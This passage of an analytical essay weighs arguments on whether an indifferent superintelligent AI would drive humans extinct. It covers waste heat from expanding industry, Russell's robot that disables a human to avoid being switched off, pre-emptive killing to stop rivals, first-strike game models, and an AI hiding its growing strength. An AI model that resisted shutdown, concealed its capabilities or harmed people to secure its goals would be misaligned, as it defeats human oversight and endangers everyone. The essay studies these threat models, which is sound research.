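*Q* is currently tiny. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 billion billion joules, or about 0.037 watts per square metre when averaged over the year and the Earth's whole surface. Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and the planet reflects about 30 percent of it, which leaves *F* at roughly 238.

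Suppose industry adds a tenth of that, or 24 watts per square metre. This is about 640 times today's figure, so reaching it takes between nine and ten doublings. The fourth root of 1.1 is 1.024, so the temperature rises by 2.4 percent. If *T*₀ is 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, the warming is about 6°C. Balbi and Lingam use the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, which gives 7°C. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) also reports 7°C for almost exactly this much heat.

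Warming of 6 or 7°C would be a catastrophe but would not kill everyone. The danger comes from the next few doublings of energy use, because each one adds as much heat as all the earlier ones combined. The figures below start from today's energy use and a surface temperature of 288 kelvin.

| Doublings | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 1.4°C |
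| 9 | 19 | 6°C |
| 10 | 38 | 11°C |
| 11 | 76 | 21°C |
| 12 | 153 | 38°C |
| 13 | 306 | 66°C |

The Earth's surface now averages about 15°C. After eleven doublings the average would be 36°C, and in humid air at that temperature even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) takes 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, as the outer limit of habitability. By this formula, the average would reach that limit after between thirteen and fourteen doublings.

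These numbers are rough. The formula leaves out changes in ice, cloud and water vapour, and more water vapour would trap more heat, so the lower rows probably understate the warming. When Balbi and Lingam applied the formula to projected waste heat in the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The table would overstate warming during a very fast industrial build-up, because it shows the temperature at which the planet would settle, and the oceans warm slowly enough to delay that by some years.

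At last year's growth rate of 1.7 percent, human energy use would take nearly four centuries to reach the 24 watts. *Population Growth, Energy Use* projects 12°C of warming by around 2370 if energy use grows by 2 percent a year, and by around 2120 if it grows by 7 percent. Yudkowsky's scenario needs much faster growth. The usual proposed mechanism, described in *The industrial explosion*, is robot factories that build more and better robot factories. If such an economy began at the size of today's and doubled every year, it would pass 24 watts in its tenth year and reach the bottom row of the table three or four years later. Nobody has built a factory that copies itself without human help, so the doubling time is a guess. With a longer one, such as ten years, an AI that always has a use for more power would still reach the same levels, only later.

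Better engineering does not remove the limit, because an AI with an open-ended goal would use whatever energy it saved to run more machines. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect a similar pattern, in which AI first cuts the world's waste heat by running industry better than people do, and then an autonomous industrial system expands until the savings are gone and the planet overheats. Their curves are only illustrative, and the paper does not estimate the planet's limit.

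The danger from an AI's power use depends on the source of the power. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Most sunlight turns into heat anyway, so Zhu and Zhu class solar and wind power as safe. Balbi and Lingam show that solar power still adds some heat, because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. If panels reflect 10 percent of the light, about 22 of every 100 watts they absorb are extra heat. Covering the planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C, but crops would lose all their light well before the panels covered that much. An AI that runs on sunlight collected on Earth would therefore starve people by taking their land, while one that runs on fusion could kill them with heat even if it left them their land.

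The AI might stop heating the Earth at some point for its own reasons, since its machines have temperature limits too and most computers work better when they are cool. It would presumably hold the planet at whatever temperature suited its equipment, but there is no reason to expect that people could live at that temperature. It might also put its heavy industry in space, where the heat would not warm the Earth.

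Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, considers side effects the more serious route to extinction. Replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that climate damage from the by-products of rapid industrialization is both much more important than a Dyson sphere and easier to believe in. The arithmetic supports him, since capturing all the Sun's output would take about 44 doublings of today's energy use, while a dozen doublings on the Earth's surface would produce enough heat to kill most people. Greenhouse gases could add to this waste heat. Those people have already released trap around seventy times as much heat as all their machines give off directly, and an AI would have no motive of its own to clean up its emissions.

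But Christiano brought up by-products while disagreeing with Soares. He thinks that keeping the Earth livable would delay a superintelligent AI by perhaps a month, a loss so small that the slightest preference for or against people would decide whether it did so. He expects the delay to matter more when several AIs are fighting one another, since a lead of a few days might then decide which of them gets most of the resources. He considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and thinks it possible but less likely that an AI that doesn't care at all would kill people incidentally for resources. Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If Christiano is right about rivalry, though, the AIs would be in more of a hurry but could still be indifferent to people in the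 sense that matters here.

### What people have done to other species

Humans are the only species so far to have overwhelming power over the others, and the harm they have done to other species can be explained without much hatred. Bar-On and colleagues report that about half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and that human activity contributed. The total mass of wild land mammals is now about a seventh of what it was before those extinctions. Whaling and other hunting cut the mass of marine mammals to about a fifth of its earlier level. Mongabay's *Biomass study finds people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018) quotes the oceanographer Paul Falkowski, who gives the motives as "food or pleasure."

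Hunting for meat or oil resembles the first route, since the hunter wants what the animal is made of. Clearing land is closer to the example of the builder and the anthill. Total plant biomass has roughly halved since before civilization, and animals that lived in the lost forests and grasslands disappeared too, usually without anyone targeting them. The Xerces blue, a small butterfly, lived on San Francisco's sand dunes. People built houses over the dunes, and nobody has seen the butterfly alive since the early 1940s.

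People also eradicate species deliberately, but seldom out of hostility in the strict sense. The Tasmanian government paid a bounty for every dead thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, because sheep farmers blamed it for their losses. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. The farmers wanted to protect their sheep, so this was pre-emption in the argument's terms.

Like Eden's example of the sea mink, these cases show that extermination without malice is possible, not that it is normal. Bar-On and colleagues measured mass, and a species can lose most of its mass and survive. Despite whaling, no species of great whale has died out. Scarce whales were expensive to find, so hunting became unprofitable before they were all gone, and most countries later agreed to stop. The first reason is Soares's own test, which in this case favoured the whales' survival. The second depended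 partly on people who cared about whales, and an indifferent AI would not.

The species that died out also tended to be vulnerable in particular ways. Large animals breed slowly and yield a lot of meat, and the Xerces blue butterfly had no habitat besides the one it lost. Humans are also large and breed slowly, but they live on every continent and can eat almost anything, so in range and diet they seem more like ants than like the Xerces blue.

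### The trouble with ants

People explaining this argument compare humanity to ants more often than to any other animal. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, uses the example of suburbs rather than Eden's motorway and concludes that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours could bring about human extinction "for the very same reason" that builders kill ants.

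Builders have destroyed an enormous number of ant nests, but ants are not extinct and still live under the patios of finished houses. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that land arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, have more than three times the mass of humanity. Termites, which people deliberately poison, weigh about as much as all humans together. If a superintelligence treated people as people treat ants, many people would die, but the species would survive.

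The analogy shows that killing requires no malice, which is the narrower point Torres wanted to make against critics who think the argument needs an "evil" machine. It cannot show that indifference would lead to extinction, because ants have survived human construction. They are small and breed quickly, so they can live in gaps that builders have no use for. People have also built on only a small part of the land. Finally, people need much of what ants need. They would not build a suburb that reached 80°C or lacked oxygen, so ants get tolerable conditions there without anyone intending it.

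This last reason is the one that an AI could remove, because machines that run on electricity and tolerate heat do not need rain, soil or a mild climate. For the comparison to include that, the builders would have to prefer temperatures too hot for ants to survive. They would then kill even the ants under the patio, without having anything against them.

### Survivors in remote places

People have survived ice ages and plagues, and some would very likely survive a nuclear war. Many forecasters expect that some would also survive an AI takeover. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, cites a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about global catastrophes. The participant said the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing nearly everybody is hard. The contest counted humanity as extinct if fewer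 than 5,000 people were left. Some populations live in remote, harsh places that a nuclear or biological attack might miss, and an AI might not bother to hunt down people who posed no threat to it.

AISafety.info replies that such people would still be exposed to whatever the AI did next. A bomb has a limited blast radius and people can become immune to a disease, but an industrial system serving a goal with no limit would stop expanding only when it ran short of matter and energy. It might scorch the Earth's surface with waste heat, chill it to make computing more efficient, capture all the sunlight or take the planet apart.

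These dangers differ in how far they reach. Taking land is local, and by Soares's test an AI would leave alone places where it had little to gain. If taking land were all it did, people on a barren island might live for generations by fishing, since the sea is hardly worth harvesting for its energy. Waste heat reaches everyone, because air and water carry it around the globe, but it would make the poles unlivable last. The South Pole averages about −50°C. If warming were even across the planet, twelve doublings of the AI's industry would bring it to roughly −12°C, which people with shelter and food could survive. The thirteenth would make it about as warm as a spring day in Paris, while the rest of the world averaged around 80°C. In reality the poles would probably warm faster than this. Even so, a polar refuge would last only one or two doublings longer than other places, which is a year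 or two if the AI's industry doubles every year.

Blocking the Sun would affect the Earth's whole surface at once. A group deep underground with a nuclear reactor and lamps for its crops could survive after everyone above had starved or frozen, perhaps for as long as it could keep the reactor running, but not if the planet were dismantled.

Whether people in remote places survive therefore depends mostly on how much energy the AI is using when it stops growing, and little on whether it notices them. If it levelled off at a hundred times humanity's current energy use, waste heat would add only about 1°C, and large populations could survive that wherever the AI had left them land. At a thousand times, there would still be refuges in the far north and south. Heat alone would kill the last survivors only if the AI kept finding uses for more power on Earth until it used several thousand times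 as much as humanity does now. This is a stricter version of condition 2 than the paperclip story suggests. A goal with no upper limit would meet it if the AI kept its industry on Earth, but many large, limited goals would not.

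## Humans as a threat or as a trading partner

Unlike a forest, people can respond to an AI's plans: they might switch it off, build a rival, go to war with it or offer to work for it. How an AI that gives their survival no weight deals with them therefore depends on *b*, their instrumental value in the inequality *w* + *b* > *c*. If they are dangerous enough, the AI has a reason to kill them even if it has no use for their land.

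### Self-preservation without a survival instinct

Some scientists think a machine would have no motive to attack people. Pinker argues in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book, that the fear confuses intelligence with motivation. Human reasoning comes with desires to dominate rivals and amass resources because it evolved through natural selection, a competitive process. Engineers design an AI, so it could just as easily be selfless, like the shmoos of an old American comic strip, who barbecue themselves for people to eat.

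The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone explains such behaviour better than intelligence does.

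Bostrom could accept most of this, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. Pinker infers from this separation that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate people, while Bostrom infers that it need not be kind to them. The remaining dispute is whether a machine with no wish to dominate people could have some other reason to act against them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to disable humans who might interfere with it. Replying to LeCun and Zador in an online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), he gave the example of a robot that has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct and is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A nearby human has some probability *p* of switching the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot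 has a button that switches off the human. The robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and for certain if it presses the button, so it presses the button however small *p* is.

Zador objected that the example works only because pressing the button carries no risk for the robot. Real people would retaliate, or might build protector robots, so trying to kill them would put the coffee at risk. If the attempt fails with probability *r*, the robot should attack only when *r* is smaller than *p*. An omnipotent robot would face no such risk, but it could also protect itself in endless other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that the example only had to show that the behaviour needs no emotion, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

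The example refutes the idea that a machine must have an evolved drive before it will resist people, but it does not show that resisting them means killing them. Russell objects to the force field because people lose control of the robot. Everyone survives, however, so the force field does not lead to extinction, which is the narrower question here.

People still confuse instincts with subgoals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that chatbots that resisted shutdown in tests "want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that when asked whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he instead gave Russell's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will see that it needs to survive.

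LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligence and foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. He pointed out that the robot has no reason to keep itself running once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of errands, including the quart of milk in Gallow's example, but not of open-ended goals. He also expected designers to write protections for people into the objective and add more whenever problems appeared, which denies condition 1. Even if these protections failed, he thought people would win. He noted that a virus can kill a person without being intelligent, and argued that a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. This denies condition 3, but only if the defenders have similar computing power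 and their own machine has safe goals. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who summarized the exchange, took Russell to be worried that the defending machine's goals might be misaligned too, and that it would be armed.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as proof that they correct the mistake. But Facebook's ranking software had no means of resisting the correction. The coffee robot illustrates why a more capable system would have a reason to resist, and LeCun's confidence depends on people being able to overrule such a system anyway.

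### Killing people before they build a rival

Humans might still threaten an AI that they could not switch off. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a match for the first even if the people themselves were not. The AI could make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever they built next, or it could monitor everyone on Earth while they tried to evade the monitoring. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than either, in which case the AI would kill to pre-empt a threat rather than out of hostility.

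A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Even if the guards used ten times as much, or 1,000 watts per person, guarding eight billion people would take 8 trillion watts. That is about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output, a negligible amount for an AI with a Dyson sphere.

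An AI that gave people no weight and had no use for them would still save the energy spent guarding them by killing them, since it would have to guard them for as long as they existed but kill them only once. The reply shows instead that pre-emption is a weak motive for a very advanced AI, and that any small use for living people could outweigh it. The commenter suggested trade, scientific interest and uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond as reasons to keep people alive.

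The same 8 trillion watts would be a larger share of a weaker AI's energy. It is about two fifths of all the energy humanity now uses, and an AI at that stage would not control the whole supply. The AI might use less energy by guarding only the factories that make advanced chips, without which nobody could train a rival, but governments with armies would want them back. Destroying the factories would be quicker but would leave the AI with no source of chips. Christiano, in the same thread, considers it especially plausible that weak AIs would kill many people during a takeover. They might carry out threats they had made to get people to back down, or kill people because they found no other way to be sure that people were harmless.

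A weak AI is also the least able to kill everyone and the most likely to lose, as Zador's objection implies. Another participant in the thread thinks the first AI to try may lack the means to succeed, and a failed attempt would probably put people on guard against the next. A pre-emptive attack is therefore most dangerous when an AI is strong enough to win but not yet strong enough to make people harmless with little effort. That period could last weeks or years, depending on how fast AI improves.

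War between AIs would have a similar effect even if each was very powerful, because any energy an AI used on guards would be unavailable for fighting its rival. People might also give the rival data centres or information, and the AI could kill them to prevent that. People wouldn't necessarily be safer if several AIs kept one another in check. One commenter points out that the European colonial powers fought each other constantly while they conquered other peoples.

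In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans also have a motive to strike first. The law treats an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it has a strong reason to delete or retrain the first. The AI has an equally strong reason to prevent this, and because it would expect the police and the army to side with the company, it has reason to fight them too. The threat of legal penalties would do little to deter it if it already expected to be deleted.

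They model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI, and the AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of value.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
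| **Humans ignore the AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, if humans attack the AI, it gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do. The same holds for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side needs to hate the other, but the result depends on the assumption that striking first gives an advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game.

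### Work that machines cannot yet do

An AI that killed people too early might destroy itself. Pinker calls an AI without human cooperation "an impotent brain in a vat." He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI that designs a better chip still needs someone to make it, in a plant that requires a great deal of energy, materials from all over the world and dust-free air.

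The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, writes that people already supply an AI with almost everything it could want. They mine rare earths for it, build its power stations and data centres, and put it in charge of their weapons. He does not expect AI to destroy humanity, but he describes how a superintelligence could do so if it wished. It would wait a century while people built robots able to do every human job and came to rely on AI for everything, then switch itself off without warning.

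That story shows that an AI's dependence on people protects them only until machines can do their work, such as running a chip plant, and many companies are developing such machines. A patient AI would lose little by waiting, but it might not have a century, because people could replace it or build a rival in the meantime. It could therefore have a reason to act before rivals appear and a reason to wait until it no longer needs human workers. Nobody knows which reason would be stronger, though it probably depends on how quickly robots improve.

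### Trading with ants

People could still have something to sell after machines had taken over most of the work. The usual objection is that machines would not trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do useful work, but humans don't hire them because they can't tell ants what they want done or what they would pay. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks or look for smoke inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about three dollars' worth of sugar a day. For perhaps five dollars, it could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, whereas a human cleaner costs about 35 dollars an hour.

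AIs and people can communicate, so they would not face this obstacle. Grace admits that people may have less to offer an AI than ants could offer people, since ants can do things that humans can't. But even a creature with no skills can trade by agreeing to get out of the way. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both they and the people living there would gain.

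Soares accepts that people could be useful but doubts that they would be the most useful thing an AI could make from the same atoms. It might build a better trading partner, or a drone that doesn't ask for payment. When cars replaced horses, the horse population fell sharply, and he thinks cattle may go the same way once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. (The horses that remain owe their lives largely to people who like horses.)

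Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the standard economic reason to expect trade between unequal partners to continue. Suppose a machine can do either ten inspections or a thousand pages of research in an hour, and a person can do one inspection and no research. The machine is better at both jobs, but the person has a comparative advantage in inspections because each one takes the machine six minutes, in which it could have written a hundred pages. The machine therefore gains if it pays the person to do an inspection for anything less than the value of those pages.

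This shows that trading with a person can be better than leaving the person alone, but not that it is better than replacing the person. If the food, land and energy that keep someone alive for an hour could run a second machine for more than six minutes, the AI would get more inspections by building the machine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached the same result with their regions model, in which an agent trades only while trade gains it more than taking does. Comparative advantage protects people while machines are scarce or people are too strong to rob.

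### How rivals settle in nature

Species with conflicting interests rarely exterminate each other when they meet. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone. Biologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and that the monkeys make rodents easier to catch. Bees sting people, but farmers protect them because they pollinate crops. People and jellyfish are dangerous to each other and mostly keep apart, and almost everyone ignores plankton. If an AI behaved like most living things, it would cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability alone would not change this, because an AI that could easily exterminate people could probably also avoid them or cooperate with them easily.

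Examples of species coexisting in nature are relevant, but they are a poor guide to the odds that people would survive alongside an indifferent superintelligence. Jellyfish live where people don't, so people give up nothing by avoiding them, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal would want the same land that people do. Counting the relationships that exist today also leaves out those that ended when one species wiped out the other. Species that live together have often had thousands of generations to adapt, while people would have almost no time to adapt to a superintelligence. Finally, human indifference is safe for plankton only because people have little use for the surface of the ocean, while the Xerces blue butterfly went extinct because people built on its habitat.

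### When peace pays

Fighting destroys resources that both sides could have used, so there is often a way to divide them that both prefer to war. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the winner with the other 80. If the AI has a 10 percent chance of winning, it can expect 8 units from fighting and humanity can expect 72. Any agreement that gives the AI between 8 and 28 units and humanity the rest is better for both.

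With a 50 percent chance of winning, the AI can expect 40 units from war, so it will not settle for less. At 90 percent, its minimum rises to 72. As its advantage grows, the war would probably also become shorter and do less damage. The table shows the smallest share the AI would accept in several cases. A risk-neutral AI cares only about the average number of units it expects. The cautious AI values resources by their square root, so four times as many units are worth only twice as much to it, and it prefers a modest guaranteed share to a gamble on everything.

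| AI's chance of winning | Units the war destroys | Smallest share a risk-neutral AI accepts | Smallest share a cautious AI accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 72 | 65 |
| 99% | 5 | 94 | 93 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

If people need 5 units to survive, an agreement can save them in every row but the last, where they could keep only about 1 unit. If they could live on a billionth of a unit, even the smallest saving from avoiding a war would be enough to keep them alive. But the example assumes that peace is safe for the AI. If people might build a rival after signing, the AI would also have to count that danger against the agreement.

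The cautious column shows why the philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, proposed training AIs to avoid risk. He valued the world at roughly a quadrillion dollars and calculated that a risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over would want more than $500 trillion to refrain, while a cautious one would accept much less. He thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies for the same reason, because most people there have a lot to lose. In the table, caution halves the amount the AI would want when its chances are even but makes almost no difference when it is nearly certain to win. MacAskill limits the proposal to fairly early AIs, which could not be sure of success.

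An AI would also need to believe the offer. It has no legal right to payment, and it may suspect that the negotiation is a test that its developers have already run thousands of times. To make payment enforceable, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They have in mind contracts for ordinary business, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. They don't propose a contract not to fight, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. In their model, each deal earns each side 3 units. An attack on a peaceful partner earns 5,000 but ends all trade, so after 1,667 deals each trading partner has earned more than an attacker would.

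However, the 1,667 deals must all lie in the future. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed, but that is true only if the discount is slight. If each deal has more than a 0.06 percent chance of being the last, the expected number of future deals is below 1,667 and attacking has the higher payoff. An AI that expected robots to replace its human partners soon would therefore do better by attacking. Even with endless trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome under their payoffs, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. The right to make contracts gives both sides a good reason to keep the peace, provided each trusts the other to do so.

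Trust is harder to maintain when one side is getting stronger. Suppose the AI in the table has a 10 percent chance of winning this year and will have a 90 percent chance next year. It may promise to accept 8 units forever, but next year it could demand 72, leaving people with 28 at most. People who foresee this can expect 72 units if they fight now, so they have a reason to attack an AI that has done nothing to them. The AI does best if it can hide its growing strength until next year.

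Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to AIs within a wide margin of human ability. They accept that a much stronger system may need nothing from people and be able to attack them without danger, although they think comparative advantage could delay that point for a long time. Trade and bargaining might therefore protect people during the years when an AI could still lose. Once condition 3 is fully met, the AI risks nothing by fighting, and people would need to offer it something it could not get from their land or atoms.

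### Payment from aliens or simulators

The remaining suggestion is that aliens who valued other civilizations might buy humanity, or a record of it, from the AI that had conquered Earth. One commenter on Soares's post thought this more likely than the AI keeping people for its own amusement, because there may be very many alien civilizations and only one of them would have to care.

An AI's reward for sparing people could also come from humans in a world where they had kept control. Christiano suggests that those humans could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to the ones that treat their simulated humans kindly. An AI that had really won could not be certain that it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare people in case it was. He also mentions a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence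 of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, and so has a reason to act as it would like them to act.

Such a payment need not be large if sparing people takes few enough resources. Christiano guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, and he thinks people would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. If the payment were exactly one billionth, an AI that gave up a trillionth by sparing people should do so if it thinks the chance of being paid is more than one in a thousand. An AI that gave up a billionth would only break even if it were certain of being paid. These estimates are little more than guesses, and one participant in the thread complained that the question of human survival had come to depend on rounding errors. Partly because of these arguments, the same participant put the chance that an AI would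 kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover at about 20 percent, down from 50 percent.

Soares replied that he finds a sale to aliens plausible and does not claim with high confidence that humanity would get nothing. He has called evidential cooperation "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely, though he has not published a full rebuttal. He says people who ask why an AI would kill them usually want to know why it wouldn't leave them alone or trade with them, and are not thinking about alien zoos. He also expects the AI to sell stored brain patterns. It could record everyone's brain, burn their bodies for fuel and sell the recordings later, so a buyer's money might pay for the copying without giving the AI any reason to keep people alive.

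## Whether "indifferent" is a coherent category

Outside payments matter most for an AI that has no reason of its own to keep people alive. Some critics doubt that anyone will build such an AI. It can also seem odd to call a system indifferent to people if it watches them constantly, lies to them and kills them on purpose. The second doubt is easier to address because it comes from the word "indifferent" itself.

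### Three meanings of the word

"Indifferent" can mean having no feelings about something, giving it no attention, or giving it no weight in a choice. The extinction argument needs only the last of these. A surgeon may feel nothing while cutting into a patient she is trying hard to save. A driver who runs over a hedgehog without noticing might have braked if he had seen it. A man who would not pay a penny to choose between a red pen and a blue one gives the colour no weight.

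Whether an AI has feelings doesn't determine whether it is indifferent to people. An AI with no inner life could protect people if their survival were among its final goals. Rich feelings, meanwhile, wouldn't guarantee that an AI took people into account when it acted. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a common misconception that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. Developers already train AI systems to pursue complex strategies, whether or not those systems experience anything.

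An AI can be indifferent to people and still pay close attention to them, as a rat-catcher does to rats. An AI whose goals left people out might study them more closely than any psychologist does, and spend years being charming to them, because they could switch it off.

A simple test separates weight from the other two. The AI chooses between two futures that are the same in everything its goals cover, but people are alive in one and dead in the other. An indifferent AI would give up nothing to get one rather than the other. The philosopher David Pearce finds "nothing obviously incoherent" about a callously indifferent superintelligence, at least before one reflects on what intelligence involves (Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*).

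### Killing on purpose without hostility

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths and, if so, whether it belonged to a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. They place an event that fits several categories in the first of them. An intent to kill only some people is enough if nearly everyone dies as a result, much as the law may treat a murderer who also kills bystanders as having murdered them too.

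Their unintentional scenario begins with robots that win legal rights and come to outnumber people as customers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. The machines kill some violent protesters "as pests", but most of the remaining people starve.

In the scenario classified as intentional killing by AI, two AI systems take over the internet and, with help from human allies, win a war. The survivors live pleasantly under machine rule until the machines have built an economy that runs without humans. The AIs then harvest the biosphere, including people, as fuel and building material for a new generation of carbon-based machines.

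The machines need not hate anyone in either story. They could put zero weight on human survival in both, even though only one counts as intentional. Intent describes how an AI comes to kill people, while the weight it puts on their survival is part of why it does.

A road builder who kills ants to stop them from tunneling under roadbeds does so intentionally but need not be hostile to them, and the same is true of an AI that kills people pre-emptively. Harvesting people for their carbon is a less clear case, because the deaths themselves do not serve the AI's goal of obtaining carbon. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in that position intends to kill or only foresees the deaths. Critch and Tsimerman call the killing intentional, which seems reasonable when machines seek people out to collect them.

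An agent can intend to kill people and still care about them. One imagined motive for a small group that sets out to destroy humanity is the belief that death would end people's suffering. An AI with that belief would intend every death while giving human welfare a great deal of weight.

### Care too weak to change anything

Condition 1 of the argument sets the weight *w* to exactly zero, which is suspiciously precise. Randomly drawn desires almost never produce that value in Gallow's model. Christiano, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, suspects that most minds don't have simple, coherent preferences. He sees many ways an AI could care a little about the civilization that created it, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it won't. He could see the chance that it cares at all being as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent.

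However, a weight above zero does not necessarily save anyone. Suppose the earlier AI, which divides 100 units between its output *x* and human habitat *h*, has utility *x* + 0.5*h*. People need 20 units of habitat, but each unit the AI moves from habitat to output gains it 1 and loses it 0.5, so it moves them all and leaves people nothing. The same happens at any weight below 1, even 0.99.

The result changes if each extra unit of habitat matters less to the AI than the one before. Suppose its utility is *x* + *w* ln(*h*). One more unit of habitat is worth about *w*/*h*, while a unit of output is always worth 1. The AI stops taking habitat when the two are equal, which leaves *h* = *w*. It never takes everything, because the logarithm falls without limit as *h* approaches zero. But if *w* is 1, it leaves only one unit of habitat, and people die because they need twenty.

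Suppose instead that output has diminishing returns too, so the AI's utility is ln(*x*) + *w* ln(*h*). The AI then leaves people a fixed share of the total, *w*/(1 + *w*), so the amount they get grows with the total. That amount becomes much larger once the AI has spread into space and has far more than 100 units to divide.

| The AI's utility | Habitat left out of 100 units | Habitat left out of 100 billion units |
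|---|---|---|
| *x* + 0.5*h* | 0 | 0 |
| *x* + ln(*h*) | 1 | 1 |
| ln(*x*) + 0.01 ln(*h*) | 1 | 990 million |
| *x*, plus a bonus of 5 if *h* is at least 20 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*, plus a bonus of 25 if *h* is at least 20 | 20 | 20 |

An AI of the third kind becomes safer as it grows richer. With 100 billion units to share out, a weight of one billionth would leave people about 100 units, five times what they need. Growing richer does not make the other kinds safer. An AI that cares slightly about people may therefore do exactly what an indifferent one does, and the argument for extinction applies equally to both. Condition 1 is stricter than it needs to be, because it is enough that the AI's care for people never changes its choice.

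### What sparing people would cost

Christiano's case against Soares starts from his guess that an AI would lose between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by sparing people, mostly through delay. A rough calculation supports this guess. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year a year as the universe expands. Because volume is proportional to the cube of distance, each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach. A month of delay puts about one part in 60 billion out of reach, which is within his range.

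Christiano compares this with what people spend on things they care little about. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. He writes that most societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, on not killing people who mostly don't matter to them, on helping aliens, on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI cared about humanity as much as humanity cares about any of these, it would use the resources needed to keep people alive. Christiano thinks Soares left out the crux, which is whether an AI would have even a tiny preference of this kind.

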